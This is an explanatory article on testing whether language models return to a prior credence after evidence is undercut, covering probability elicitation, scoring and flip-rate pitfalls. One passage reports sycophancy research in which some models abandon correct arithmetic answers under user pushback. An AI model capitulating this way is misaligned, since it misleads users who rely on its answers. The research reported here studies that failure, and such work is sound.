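A third answer option, besides "she will" and "she will not", lets a model withdraw a conclusion without denying it. Belief-R, a dataset from 2024, uses this format, which is based on a psychology experiment. A typical item states that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It seems to follow that she will study late. A further statement then says that if the library stays open, she will study late there. This raises the possibility that the library is closed, so the best answer is now that she may or may not study late. A model that answers "she will not" has denied the conclusion when it should only have withdrawn it.

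Models don't always use such an option when they should. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence that annotators collected. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. According to the dataset's labels, the evidence conflicts for 150 claims and is insufficient for 35.

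Xu counted how often each model still answered "supports" or "refutes" for these claims. In a second version of the test, the model first listed the evidence on each side and then gave its verdict with the list in its context.

| Model | Took a side when evidence was insufficient | Took a side when evidence conflicted | Same, after listing the evidence | Share of those verdicts with opposing evidence in the model's own list |
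|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% | 29% | 18% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 30% | 22% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 48% | 39% | 47% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20% | 21% | 25% | 35% |

Listing the evidence helped three of the models, although GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of reporting a conflict where there was none also rose from 9% to 20%. The last column shows that the models often took a side after writing down evidence against it.

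The models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Xu's standard prompt described in detail when to answer "conflicting" and gave three worked examples. With a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four answers, each of the four models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

Some of these verdicts may be reasonable, however. One of Xu's examples is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refutes it for healthy people, with a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. An earlier panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, which counts as an error because the dataset's label is "conflicting". But evidence can conflict and still favour one side strongly enough to allow high confidence. The labels are also uncertain. When two people independently reviewed 20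 of the claims, they chose the same label for only ten.

Models can also decline too often. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested models on 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixing the relevant evidence with passages about other claims. A 9-billion-parameter model gave the correct verdict on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 156. The larger models declined to decide much more often and were no more accurate when they did decide. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence, the systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have come from what the models remembered from training.

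A model's use of "cannot tell" therefore depends on the model and the prompt as well as the evidence. It also depends on which labels are available. When Xu offered Claude Haiku 4.5 only "supports", "refutes" and "not enough evidence", the model took a side on 84% of the conflicting claims.

### What should a test record?

A test of undercutting should record a probability, since "cannot tell" could accompany either a return to the prior of 0.30 or a fall to 0.05. It should also offer an explicit way to decline, preferably with separate answers for "the evidence conflicts" and "there is no usable evidence". This shows whether the model would take a side in practice, and whether it treats a worthless reading as missing evidence or as evidence for the other side. Neither answer should automatically count as correct, because a model whose remaining evidence supports 0.95 should usually affirm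 the claim.

Finally, the tester should give the model one more piece of sound evidence and ask for the probability again. In the lead example, suppose a second instrument, as accurate as the first was supposed to be, gives a positive reading after the undercutter.

| How the model treats the first reading | Credence after the undercutter | Credence after the new positive |
|---|---|---|
| Stops counting it | 0.30 | 0.79 |
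| Reports the prior, but counts the reading again later | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Stops counting it, and distrusts every other instrument too | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Counts it as a sign of clean water | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The first three models give the same correct answer after the undercutter, and only the new reading distinguishes them. The new reading doesn't measure weight in Li and colleagues' sense, because a test of known accuracy should add the same 2.20 nats regardless of how much evidence the current credence is based on. Measuring weight requires a claim about an unknown rate, such as a coin's bias or the share of a district's samples that contain lead.

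## How can a language model's confidence be read?

A test of undercutting needs the model's probability before the evidence, after the evidence, and after the undercutter. There are four common ways to get these probabilities, and they measure different things. Under some of them, a model that has correctly gone back to 0.30 can look as if it has reversed its verdict.

To compare them, suppose the model reads this text each time:

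> In one district, 12 of every 40 water samples contain lead. An instrument reads positive for 90% of samples with lead and 10% of samples without it. The instrument read positive for sample 14. It was printing random readings that day.

The reading is worthless, so the correct credence is the district's rate of 0.30, which has log-odds of −0.85.

### The probability of "Yes"

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. The tester ends the text with "Does sample 14 contain lead? Answer Yes or No. Final answer:" and looks up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Suppose these are 0.24 and 0.56, with the remaining 0.20 spread over all other tokens. Dividing 0.24 by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.30 for "Yes". The log-odds are log(0.24/0.56), or −0.85. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) uses this procedure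 for multiple-choice questions, with a fixed phrase before the answer and single-token labels.

Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" can hide a refusal to answer. If "Yes" had a probability of 0.003 and "No" 0.007, the result would still be 0.30, but 99% of the probability would lie on other words, perhaps on the first word of "I can't tell". The tester should therefore also record the combined probability.

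This method needs access to token probabilities. Anyone can compute them for a model with public weights, but a company's interface may return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none. If it returns only those for "No" and "no", the tester has no probability for "Yes".

If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the last token mostly reflects what it has just written. *TERMINATOR* (2026) tracked a measure of token confidence through models' written reasoning and found that it spiked where the final answer first appeared. A model that has just written "so lead is unlikely" will put nearly all its probability on "No". The tester can get round this by repeating the reasoning many times and averaging the probabilities. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.99 in 6 of 20 runs and 0.01 in the other 14. The average is 0.30. (Averaging the log-odds and then converting back would give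 0.14, so the tester must average first.)

The probability that a model writes "Yes" need not match the credence that its other behaviour suggests. A weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30%, and has to say either "rain" or "dry", will say "dry" every time. Similarly, a model might correctly work out a credence of 0.30 but give "Yes" a probability of only 0.02, which looks like a reversal. The tester could catch this by asking the same question without the instrument's reading, since "Yes" should be near 0.02 there too. But a model whose credence had wrongly fallen to 0.05 might also give "Yes" about 0.02, and the comparison would miss this real error.

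### Two complete answers

The tester can instead compare whole sentences. The text now ends with "Conclusion:", and the tester supplies two continuations, "The sample contains lead" and "The sample does not contain lead". The tester then computes the probability the model assigns to each, without having the model write either.

*Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) gives the quantity needed for each token, which is the logarithm of its probability given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Adding these up gives the log-probability of the whole sentence. Here the words "The sample" begin both sentences, so they cancel. Suppose the rest comes out as follows:

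| Continuation | Log-probability of each remaining word | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| contains lead | −2.1, −0.2 | −2.3 |
| does not contain lead | −1.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.2 | −1.5 |

The difference is −0.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.31.

That figure depends heavily on the wording. If the second sentence were "The sample is free of lead", and the log-probabilities of its remaining words summed to −3.0 because the phrase is less common, the difference would be +0.7 and the probability 0.67, even though the water and the evidence were the same. Longer sentences also tend to score lower, because each extra word adds a negative term. Dividing each sum by the number of words reduces this bias, but the result is no longer a difference in log-odds, so the tester can't compare it with the reading's weight of 2.20 nats.

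The tester can use the change in the difference between the two answers' scores from one version of the text to another. If a sentence is at the same disadvantage in every version, the disadvantage cancels out, but an undercutter might change that disadvantage. A message such as "the reading does not show that the sample contains lead" puts most of one answer's words into the text, and models often repeat recent phrases. The message should therefore share as few words as possible with either answer. An undercutter could also make "The sample may contain lead" the most likely conclusion, which the tester would detect only by scoring that sentence along with the two firm answers.

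This method needs more access than the first, because the interface must give probabilities for text the tester supplies, not only for the model's own output. When the model reasons first, both sentences follow the same written reasoning, which may already have settled the matter, so the tester again has to average over many runs.

### Counting answers over many runs

A tester who can see only the model's answers can ask the same question many times and count. The prompt asks for a final line reading "Yes" or "No", and the model's random choice of tokens makes the answers vary. If k of n runs end in "Yes", the log-odds are estimated as

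log((k + 0.5)/(n − k + 0.5))

With 60 "Yes" answers in 200 runs, the log-odds of "Yes" are log(60.5/140.5), or −0.84. Adding 0.5 to each count makes little difference here, but without it the log-odds would be infinite whenever all the runs agreed.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, used this method to study how hints change models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They ran two of their three models on each of 800 questions, 500 times without a hint and 500 times with a hint from each of three sources. This took 1.6 million runs per model, so they used only small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

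Counting answers over repeated runs suits models that reason before answering, because each run includes the model's reasoning and the count shows how often that reasoning leads to each answer. A precise estimate takes many runs. With 20 runs, the margin of error around a true rate of 0.30 extends from about 0.14 to 0.53, so the tester couldn't tell a return to a prior of 0.30 from a move to 0.50. With 200 runs, the range narrows to about 0.24 to 0.37.

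Log-odds estimated from counts become unreliable when nearly all the runs agree. In 200 runs, the highest possible log-odds are log(200.5/0.5), or 5.99. A single "No" lowers them to 4.89, a drop of 1.10 nats, or half the weight of the positive reading. Guo and colleagues simulated models whose log-odds shifted by the same average amount from every starting point. The measured shift was roughly constant at middling probabilities, but finite counts compressed it near 0 and 1. A tester could therefore see a small loss of confidence after an undercutter when the true loss was large.

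The share of runs that give each answer also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, a model choosing directly between "Yes" at 0.30 and "No" at 0.70 outputs "Yes" in 30% of runs. At 0.6, the log-odds are divided by 0.6 and "Yes" appears in about 20%. The tester also has to decide what to do with runs that give neither answer. Guo and colleagues left unreadable answers out of most of their counts. This makes sense for multiple-choice questions, but in a test of undercutting it could discard the runs in which the model suspended judgement.

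Counting answers over repeated runs can also misstate a model's confidence, as with the forecaster. If a model concludes in every run that lead has a 30% chance, and so always answers "No", it gives no "Yes" answers in 200 runs. Its measured log-odds are then −5.99, far below the −0.85 that corresponds to a 30% chance.

### A probability the model states

The simplest method is to ask the model "What is the probability that sample 14 contains lead?" and require the last line of its answer to have the form "Probability: NN%". An answer of 30% converts to log-odds of −0.85. The method needs no special access to the model, and it avoids the forecaster's problem because the model does not have to choose a side.

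A model can state its confidence immediately or after written reasoning, and reasoning can change the number a great deal. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models' probabilities with the ones that Bayes' rule requires. Models generally broke the rule when they answered without reasoning, but did much better when they could reason and run code. In the lead example, a model that reasons can calculate the answer from the stated rates. This tests whether it can apply Bayes' rule, but it may respond differently to a news story that gives no rates. The tester should at least allow the same amount of reasoning in every version of the text.

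A model can also state the right number without understanding the undercutter. If the text had said "30% of samples contain lead", a model could have copied the 30%, so the text above says 12 in 40 instead. A model that did understand the undercutter might still say 50%, which people often use to mean "I don't know". That answer would be 0.85 nats above the correct one, and the model would look as if it were still giving the reading some weight.

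The numbers may not behave like probabilities, so they are worth checking. Filbry and colleagues asked models about related events, sometimes in separate chats and sometimes in one, and checked whether the answers were consistent. If a model gives a 60% chance that the sample contains lead and, in another chat, a 50% chance that it doesn't, the two add up to 110%, and the tester can't tell whether its credence in lead is 0.60 or 0.50.

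### How far do stated probabilities move?

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how stated probabilities respond to a single new sentence. Jhang took 240 pairs from the δ-SNLI dataset, each consisting of an image caption and a statement about the scene. Each pair came with one sentence that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely.

Some weakening sentences resemble undercutters. In Jhang's opening example, wet ground and people holding umbrellas on a street suggest rain, and then we learn of a water-splashing festival nearby. The festival could also explain the wet ground, but it isn't evidence of dry weather. Other weakening sentences are rebutters, and the dataset's labels don't separate the two.

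Jhang asked for each probability in a separate call, so the model's earlier answers were not in the prompt. Some prompts introduced the new sentence with "Here is something else you learned" and others with "Someone said that". Jhang also asked for either one probability or five, each with a weight, and took the weighted average of the five. With the two priors, this made ten questions for each pair.

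Jhang tested 13 models in 15 configurations, running some models with more than one setting or means of access. Two configurations ran on all 240 pairs and the rest on 120.

The main measure was the average movement in the labelled direction. With single estimates and sentences presented as fact, it ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points, and all 15 configurations moved the right way on average. These are the results for seven of them:

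| Model | Average movement, in points | Movement lost with "Someone said that" | Answers within 5 points of 0% or 100%, one estimate | Same, five estimates | Change in movement with five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 30% | 4% | −7.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 42% | 5% | −13.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 25% | 14% | −2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 14% | 4% | −2.3 |
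| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 24% | 18% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 39% | 23% | −2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 32% | 23% | −3.7 |

Individual answers were much less orderly than the averages. In the first two models, between 16% and 29% of the new sentences left the stated probability unchanged. Across all 15 configurations, between 5% and 25% of the sentences moved it in the wrong direction. Many of these wrong moves were probably noise. Depending on the configuration, about half to three quarters were of 10 points or less, and when Jhang asked Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B the same question twice, their two answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed by only 2.3 points. So with the smaller models, a single pair of answers is poor evidence that a model has reversed its view of a particular claim.

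The "Someone said that" wording reduced movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear reduction. Some reduction is reasonable, since an unnamed person might be wrong. But if the person is right more often than not, their report should still move credence in the same direction as the fact would, by a smaller amount. The wording also made wrong-way movement more common in all seven configurations in the table. It rose from 16% to 22% of sentences for OLMo-2-7B, and from 8% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

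The effect was large in one item about college football players, where the weakening sentence said that the players were all 10 years old. The probability Gemma 4 26B gave the claim fell from 80% to 0% when this was stated as fact, but rose to 100% when it was presented as something someone had said. Jhang's interpretation is that the model dismissed the remark as incompatible with college football, though that would not explain why its confidence rose. More generally, Jhang suggests that "someone said" can imply that the speaker has doubts, or that a model may start reasoning about the conversation instead of the claim.

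A tester should introduce the evidence in the same words in every version of the text. If the evidence is worded as "the instrument read positive" in one version and "someone reported a positive reading" in another, the second wording weakens the evidence before the undercutter appears.

Jhang says that the study cannot determine whether the models changed their probabilities too much or too little. The dataset gives only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, not how far, and nobody collected human probabilities for the same questions. Even the directions are not always reliable, since the people who originally checked the dataset judged about 9% of the weakening sentences to be strengthening ones. The results show that stated probabilities respond to evidence and how much the wording affects them, but not whether a model returned to the right probability.

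### When the answer is already 0% or 100%

The table shows that between 14% and 42% of single estimates fell within five points of 0% or 100%. This crowding matters more in a test of undercutting than in Jhang's main measure, where the prior cancels out. Suppose a model reports a prior of 60%, then answers 85% after a strengthening sentence and 30% after a weakening one. Its answers have moved 25 and 30 points in the right directions, an average of 27.5. If it had reported a prior of 100% and given the same two later answers, the movements would be −15 and 70, which also average 27.5.

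An undercutting test can't cancel out the prior, because it measures whether the model's confidence returns to it. If that confidence is 100% before the evidence, after it and after the undercutter, the model appears to have returned perfectly, but it may have ignored everything it read. The evidence had no room to raise its confidence, so there was no increase for the undercutter to remove. With a prior of 0%, evidence can raise the model's confidence, but if the model overcorrects after the undercutter, the test can't detect the error because confidence can't fall below 0%.

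Log-odds make the difficulty more obvious, because 0% and 100% become infinite. The usual remedy is to replace them with less extreme numbers, but the result then depends on which numbers are chosen. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) limits answers to between 0.5% and 99.5% before converting them, so a fall from 79% to 0% is 6.6 nats. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the same fall would be 8.2 nats.

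Rounding also matters more near 0% and 100%. If a model answers only in multiples of five, "95%" could stand for anything from 92.5% to 97.5%. That range covers 1.15 nats of log-odds, about half the evidential weight of the positive reading. Around 50%, a range of the same width covers only 0.2 nats. The best protection is to choose claims whose priors are well away from both extremes, and to leave out any for which the model itself reports an extreme prior.

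### Does asking for five estimates help?

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, asking for several weighted estimates reduced the crowding of answers near 0% or 100% in all 15 configurations, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. An example of such a set of estimates comes from Jhang's second study, in which GPT-6.1 Sol read about a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, and had to judge whether he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club.

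| Estimate | Weight | Estimate × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.075% |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.300% |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.600% |
| 3% | 0.15 | 0.450% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.500% |
| **Weighted average** | | **1.925%** |

When the model gave a single estimate in a separate call, it said 2%. In this case the longer format changed almost nothing.

In other models, asking for five estimates and averaging them made the answers much less sensitive to evidence. OLMo-2-7B's average movement fell from about 20 points to 6, and Qwen3-8B's from 18.6 to 10.7. Many sentences that had produced no change with a single estimate now produced one, often in the wrong direction. OLMo-2-7B moved the wrong way after about 40% of the sentences, up from about 16%. A tester who switched to five estimates to avoid crowding could therefore find many more apparent reversals caused by the question's format. Averaging can also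 hide a real reversal, because the average of widely spread estimates tends towards the middle. An answer that would have been 5% as a single estimate might come out at 20%.

Asking for the weights seems to cause part of the harm. In a smaller experiment in *Hearsay or Fact?*, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini moved by about 21 points on average when asked for a single estimate, by 12 or 13 when asked for five weighted estimates, and by between 18 and 19 when asked for five without weights.

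Jhang's second study separated the two possible causes, using questions with known correct answers. Asking for weights increased the average error on Bayesian problems by 2.75 percentage points, and increased two measures of error on questions that worded the same facts in different ways by 2.05 and 3.88 points. But once a model had produced its estimates and weights, using the weights in the average instead of ignoring them changed each error by less than 0.07 points. Short written arithmetic helped more with the Bayesian problems, bringing the error close to the lowest possible. For a test like the lead example, a single estimate after a few lines of working is therefore a better default than five weighted estimates, and a tester who wants the longer format should first check it on the particular model.

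### Can the question change the answer?

Asking a model how confident it is can affect its later responses. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to talk six models out of their answers to yes/no questions over several rounds of persuasion. The models gave way sooner when they had to state their confidence, although the researchers had expected this to make them more resistant. The models are now old, and the researchers mainly counted changed answers, but the result is a reason not to assume that asking about confidence is harmless.

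To check the answers, they asked a separate yes/no question after each round, read the answer from the probability of its first token, and left both out of the conversation that continued. Someone testing how a model responds to undercut evidence can do the same by copying the text at each stage and asking for the probability only in the copy. The model then doesn't see its own "79%" when it reads that the instrument was faulty, so it can't stick to that number or move away from it just for show.

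When separate copies of a model receive the different inputs, the tester doesn't observe a model revising an answer it has given. Jhang notes that the change measured with separate calls in *Hearsay or Fact?* is a difference between the probabilities a model reports for two inputs. That difference is enough to show whether an undercut reading still affects the probability the model reports. To learn how a chatbot behaves after telling a user 79%, a tester would have to leave that answer in the conversation, and also run the test with separate copies to see how much having already answered matters.

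## How is a return to the prior scored apart from a reversal?

A tester can tell a return from a reversal with three readings of the model's confidence, each from a separate copy of the text and each converted to log-odds:

- L(E), when the text contains the evidence
- L(E,D), when it contains the evidence and then the undercutter
- L(D), when it contains the undercutter without the evidence

L(D), the defeater-only baseline, replaces the prior because an undercutter may itself affect how likely the claim is, as the message about the new-plumbing instrument did. In the basic lead test, the prior and the baseline should both be 0.30.

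Two scores follow from these readings. The residue is the distance between where the model ends up and its baseline:

residue = L(E,D) − L(D)

A full undercutter should leave a residue of zero. If the evidence supported the claim, a positive residue means that it still has some influence on the model's answer, and a negative residue means that the model has overcorrected. (If the evidence counted against the claim, the tester can score the claim's negation, so that the signs keep these meanings.)

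The return fraction is the share of the evidence's effect that the undercutter removed:

return fraction = [L(E) − L(E,D)] / [L(E) − L(D)]

This score is 0 if the model ignored the undercutter, 1 if it returned fully to the prior, and more than 1 if it overcorrected. Neither score is an established benchmark metric. The notation here is assembled from measures researchers use for related purposes.

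Suppose three models have a baseline of 0.30 and all report 0.79 after the positive reading. In log-odds, L(D) is −0.85 and L(E) is 1.35, so the reading moved each model by 2.20 nats. The models then learn that the instrument was printing random readings. One ends at 0.30, one at 0.60 and one at 0.10. An ending probability of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41, so the return fraction for that model is (1.35 − 0.41)/2.20, or 0.43. The table gives all the scores, calculated from unrounded figures.

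| Credence after the undercutter | Log-odds | Residue, in nats | Return fraction | Same fraction in raw probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.85 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | +1.25 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.35 | 1.61 | 1.40 |

The model at 0.60 has removed less than half of the support that the reading added. The model at 0.10 has removed all of it and moved another 1.35 nats below the prior, as if a positive reading from a broken instrument were evidence of clean water, with a Bayes factor of about 1/4 for contamination.

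Both scores resemble measures in Ding (2026), *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, which studied sentences that lead a reader astray. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be what the man hunted until the word "ran" rules that out. Ding tested whether the abandoned reading still influenced the structure 22 models expected in a later, unrelated sentence. On average it left a residue of 0.72 nats, which was 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the man really did hunt the deer. That percentage is analogous to 1 minus the return fraction, so it is comparable to a return fraction of only 0.24.

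The return fraction has the same form as a score used in activation patching, where researchers run a neural network on two inputs, copy part of its internal state from the first run into the second, and measure how far the second output moves towards the first. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) computes the patching score from differences in log-odds between two answers, and notes that the score can be below 0 or above 1.

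### Log-odds or probability?

The last two columns of the table always match on whether a model stopped short, returned or overcorrected, because log-odds rise whenever probability does. They differ only in their measure of how far the model moved.

Log-odds better measure how much of the discredited evidence still counts, because the same weight changes a probability less when it is near 1. The model that ended at 0.60 kept 1.25 nats of the reading's support, which put it 30 percentage points above its baseline. With a baseline of 0.95, the same 1.25 nats would put it at 0.985, only 3.5 points above the baseline. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the same point about a network's internal parts. Adding 2 to an answer's score can raise its probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

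*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) also scores changes of belief on a logarithmic scale, using decibans. The lead test's 2.20 nats are about 9.5 decibans. On average, the models in that study moved in the expected direction after both supporting and refuting findings, but by very different amounts.

Probability is better than log-odds for judging how much an error matters in practice. Someone who relied on 0.60 when the right figure was 0.30 would expect 300 too many contaminated samples per thousand. With 0.985 in place of 0.95, they would expect 35 too many. Log-odds can also make trivial differences look serious. A fall from 0.5% to 0.1% is 1.6 nats, a larger movement than the third model's overcorrection, but few decisions would depend on it. It therefore makes sense to use log-odds for the main scores and give the error in percentage points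 beside them.

### What does a flip rate hide?

Many studies of how models change their minds report a flip rate, the share of items on which the model's answer switches. It is a poor measure of undercutting because, with a threshold of 0.50, a perfect return to the prior, from 0.79 to 0.30, counts as a flip, just as a reversal does.

If a model always returns exactly to its baseline, its flip rate depends entirely on the items. It flips on every item with a baseline of 0.30 and on none with a baseline of 0.60, so an equal mixture gives a flip rate of 50%. That rate alone can't show whether the model handled every item correctly or reversed half of them.

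A yes/no threshold can also hide a failure to return to the prior. If a model removes only half of the 2.20 nats that the reading added, its probability ends at 0.56 instead of 0.30, and it still answers yes, just as if it had ignored the undercutter. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a yes/no measure can miss a large effect that doesn't cross the threshold and exaggerate a small one that does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses a fractional change in log-odds as its main score, and the share of changed answers only as a cruder secondary measure.

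Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied what flip rates don't show when a user pushes back on a model's answer. They replayed a question, an answer and one line of pushback, then asked the model to answer again. A matched control omitted only the pushback. They measured a line's effect as the share of answers that flipped with it minus the share that flipped without it. They did this about 760,000 times with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None of the pushback was strictly an undercutter, but several of the results also apply to undercutting.

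Some of the questions were arithmetic problems with known answers. When a user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, often after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers about 17 points more often than wrong ones, and it showed no working for most of its flips. A flip rate doesn't distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations.

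On moral questions, which Huang and Zhang did not score as right or wrong, the same kind of opinion caused far more flips where a model was already undecided. They measured indecision by asking each question 21 times beforehand. The effect was about 40 points larger on questions where at least four answers went against the majority than on questions where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten questions with at least four minority answers, compared with 25.5 points over the whole set. A test of undercutting would have a similar problem if only one of two sets of items had baselines near 0.50.

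Huang and Zhang also replayed conversations in which the existing answer was one the model had given only occasionally. In nine of ten models, the opposing opinion increased flips back to the model's usual answer by 33 to 77 points, and the wording of the user's line made little difference. They conclude that such flips mostly reflect the model's own tendencies rather than deference to the user. A model that returns to its baseline after an undercutter may likewise be giving the answer it would have given anyway.

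When Huang and Zhang asked yes/no questions in two opposite phrasings, pressure from the user made the models more likely to say "no" to both. On the arithmetic problems, a fairly confident opposing opinion shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" by 13.5 points. If the evidence in an undercutting test always favours "yes", a general drift towards "no" would look like overcorrection. The tester should therefore ask about each sample both ways, as "Does it contain lead?" and "Is it free of lead?" Averaging the two results removes most of a constant drift, but it works less well if the answer to one phrasing is already at 0% or 100%.

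### Adding confidence bands

Labels such as "returned" and "reversed" are useful for summarising many items, but they need more than one threshold. Suppose a model counts as affirming a claim when it gives the claim a probability of 0.75 or above, denying it at 0.25 or below, and taking no side in between. These cut-offs are a convention, equivalent to odds of 3 to 1 for or against. Under them, a model that moves from 0.79 to 0.30 has stopped taking a side, while one that moves from 0.79 to 0.10 has switched to the opposite side.

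The tester also needs a margin, because a model that ends at 0.31 has effectively returned to the prior. In the lead test, 0.3 nats is a reasonable margin. It is about a seventh of the reading's weight, and it still counts a model as returned if the model answers in multiples of five and ends one step away, at 25% or 35%. The margin and the cut-offs together give five labels.

| Label | Rule | Range with a baseline of 0.30 | Range with a baseline of 0.50 |
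|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | Residue above 0.3; still affirms, though the baseline does not | 0.75 or above | 0.75 or above |
| Partly returned | Residue above 0.3; any other credence | 0.37 to 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Returned | Residue from −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.24 to 0.37 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Overcorrected | Residue below −0.3; any other credence | None | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| Reversed | Residue below −0.3; denies, though the baseline does not | Below 0.24 | 0.25 or below |

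The model that ended at 0.60 has partly returned, the one at 0.30 has returned, and the one at 0.10 has reversed.

The rules compare the model with its baseline before checking its verdict. Scoring by the verdict alone would count a model at 0.125 as having reversed after the message about new plumbing, even though 0.125 is the correct answer. It would also count a model at 0.25 in the basic lead test as having reversed, even though that model is only 0.25 nats below its baseline.

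The table also shows a weakness in the lead test. Its baseline of 0.30 is so close to the cut-off for denial that no result can be labelled "overcorrected". Any fall beyond the margin counts as a reversal, so a model at 0.23 gets the same label as a model at 0.02. At the other end, 0.79 is barely high enough to count as affirming, so a model that slipped to 0.74 would be labelled "partly returned" after a drop of only 0.3 nats.

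A district where half the samples contain lead would work better. The positive reading would then raise credence from 0.50 to 0.90, so every label could apply. Even so, a model whose credence fell from 0.90 to 0.76 would count as having retained its verdict, although it had discarded nearly half of the reading's weight. Any report of the labels should therefore include the residues.

### When the evidence barely moved the model

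The return fraction becomes unreliable when L(E) is close to L(D), because it divides by the difference between them. Suppose a model's probability is 0.30 at baseline, 0.31 after the evidence and 0.28 after the undercutter. Its return fraction is 3.1, which suggests a large overcorrection. If the probability after the evidence were 0.29 instead, the fraction would be −1.0. The residue is −0.10 nats in both cases, so by that measure the model has returned to its baseline.

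In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with the equivalent score in activation patching. When the denominator was near zero, tiny changes produced very large percentages, so they based their main results on a cruder measure, which records only whether the model still ranks the right answer first.

Averaging ratios over many items does not necessarily make the result more reliable. In *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, Franz explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has no expected value, because the denominator can come arbitrarily close to zero. In one extreme case, the average of any number of such ratios is no more informative than a single one.

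A safer summary adds up the numerators and the denominators separately before dividing. Suppose we combine the item on which a model gave 0.31 and then 0.28 with one on which it returned perfectly from 0.79 to 0.30. The average of the two return fractions is 2.0. Dividing the total movement after the undercutter, 2.34 nats, by the total effect of the evidence, 2.24 nats, gives 1.04. This pooled fraction weights each item by how far the evidence moved the model.

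The pooled fraction also needs a margin of error, and Franz recommends a method that the statistician Edgar Fieller published in 1940. Unusually, the range it gives can be infinite. This happens when the data are consistent with the evidence having no effect on average, because they then put no proper limit on the share of that effect the undercutter removed. A method that always gives a finite range can be badly wrong in such cases.

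The tester can avoid most of these difficulties by using the return fraction only for items on which the evidence moved the model by a minimum amount, such as 1 nat. It is better to select these items with one set of runs and score them with another. Otherwise the selection will favour items whose baseline was too low by chance, and comparing later answers with that baseline will make the residues look too high.

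### When opposite errors cancel

The average residue can be near zero even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model with a baseline of 0.30 ends at 0.60 on half of the items and at 0.10 on the other half. Its residues are +1.25 and −1.35 nats, which average −0.05, and its pooled return fraction is 1.02. Both averages are close to those of a perfect return, although the model did not return to its baseline on any item.

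Real comparisons show the same cancellation. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examines claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. In one experiment, two ways of compressing the same model differed in accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points on 1,000 maths problems, although 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong between the two versions and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons from published results. The two models had identical overall accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

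Averaging over models can be just as misleading. Ding also tested statements that a later sentence corrects, such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." (The correction states a new day, so it is more than an undercutter.) Ding measured how strongly a model still favoured Thursday over Monday after the correction, compared with a control in which a dinner, not the meeting, had been on Thursday. Eight of the nine models favoured the old value by 0.56 to 2.26 nats more than in the control. The ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored −2.23, meaning that the correction had pushed it away from the old value. The average over all nine is 1.2 nats, which doesn't show that one model moved in the opposite direction.

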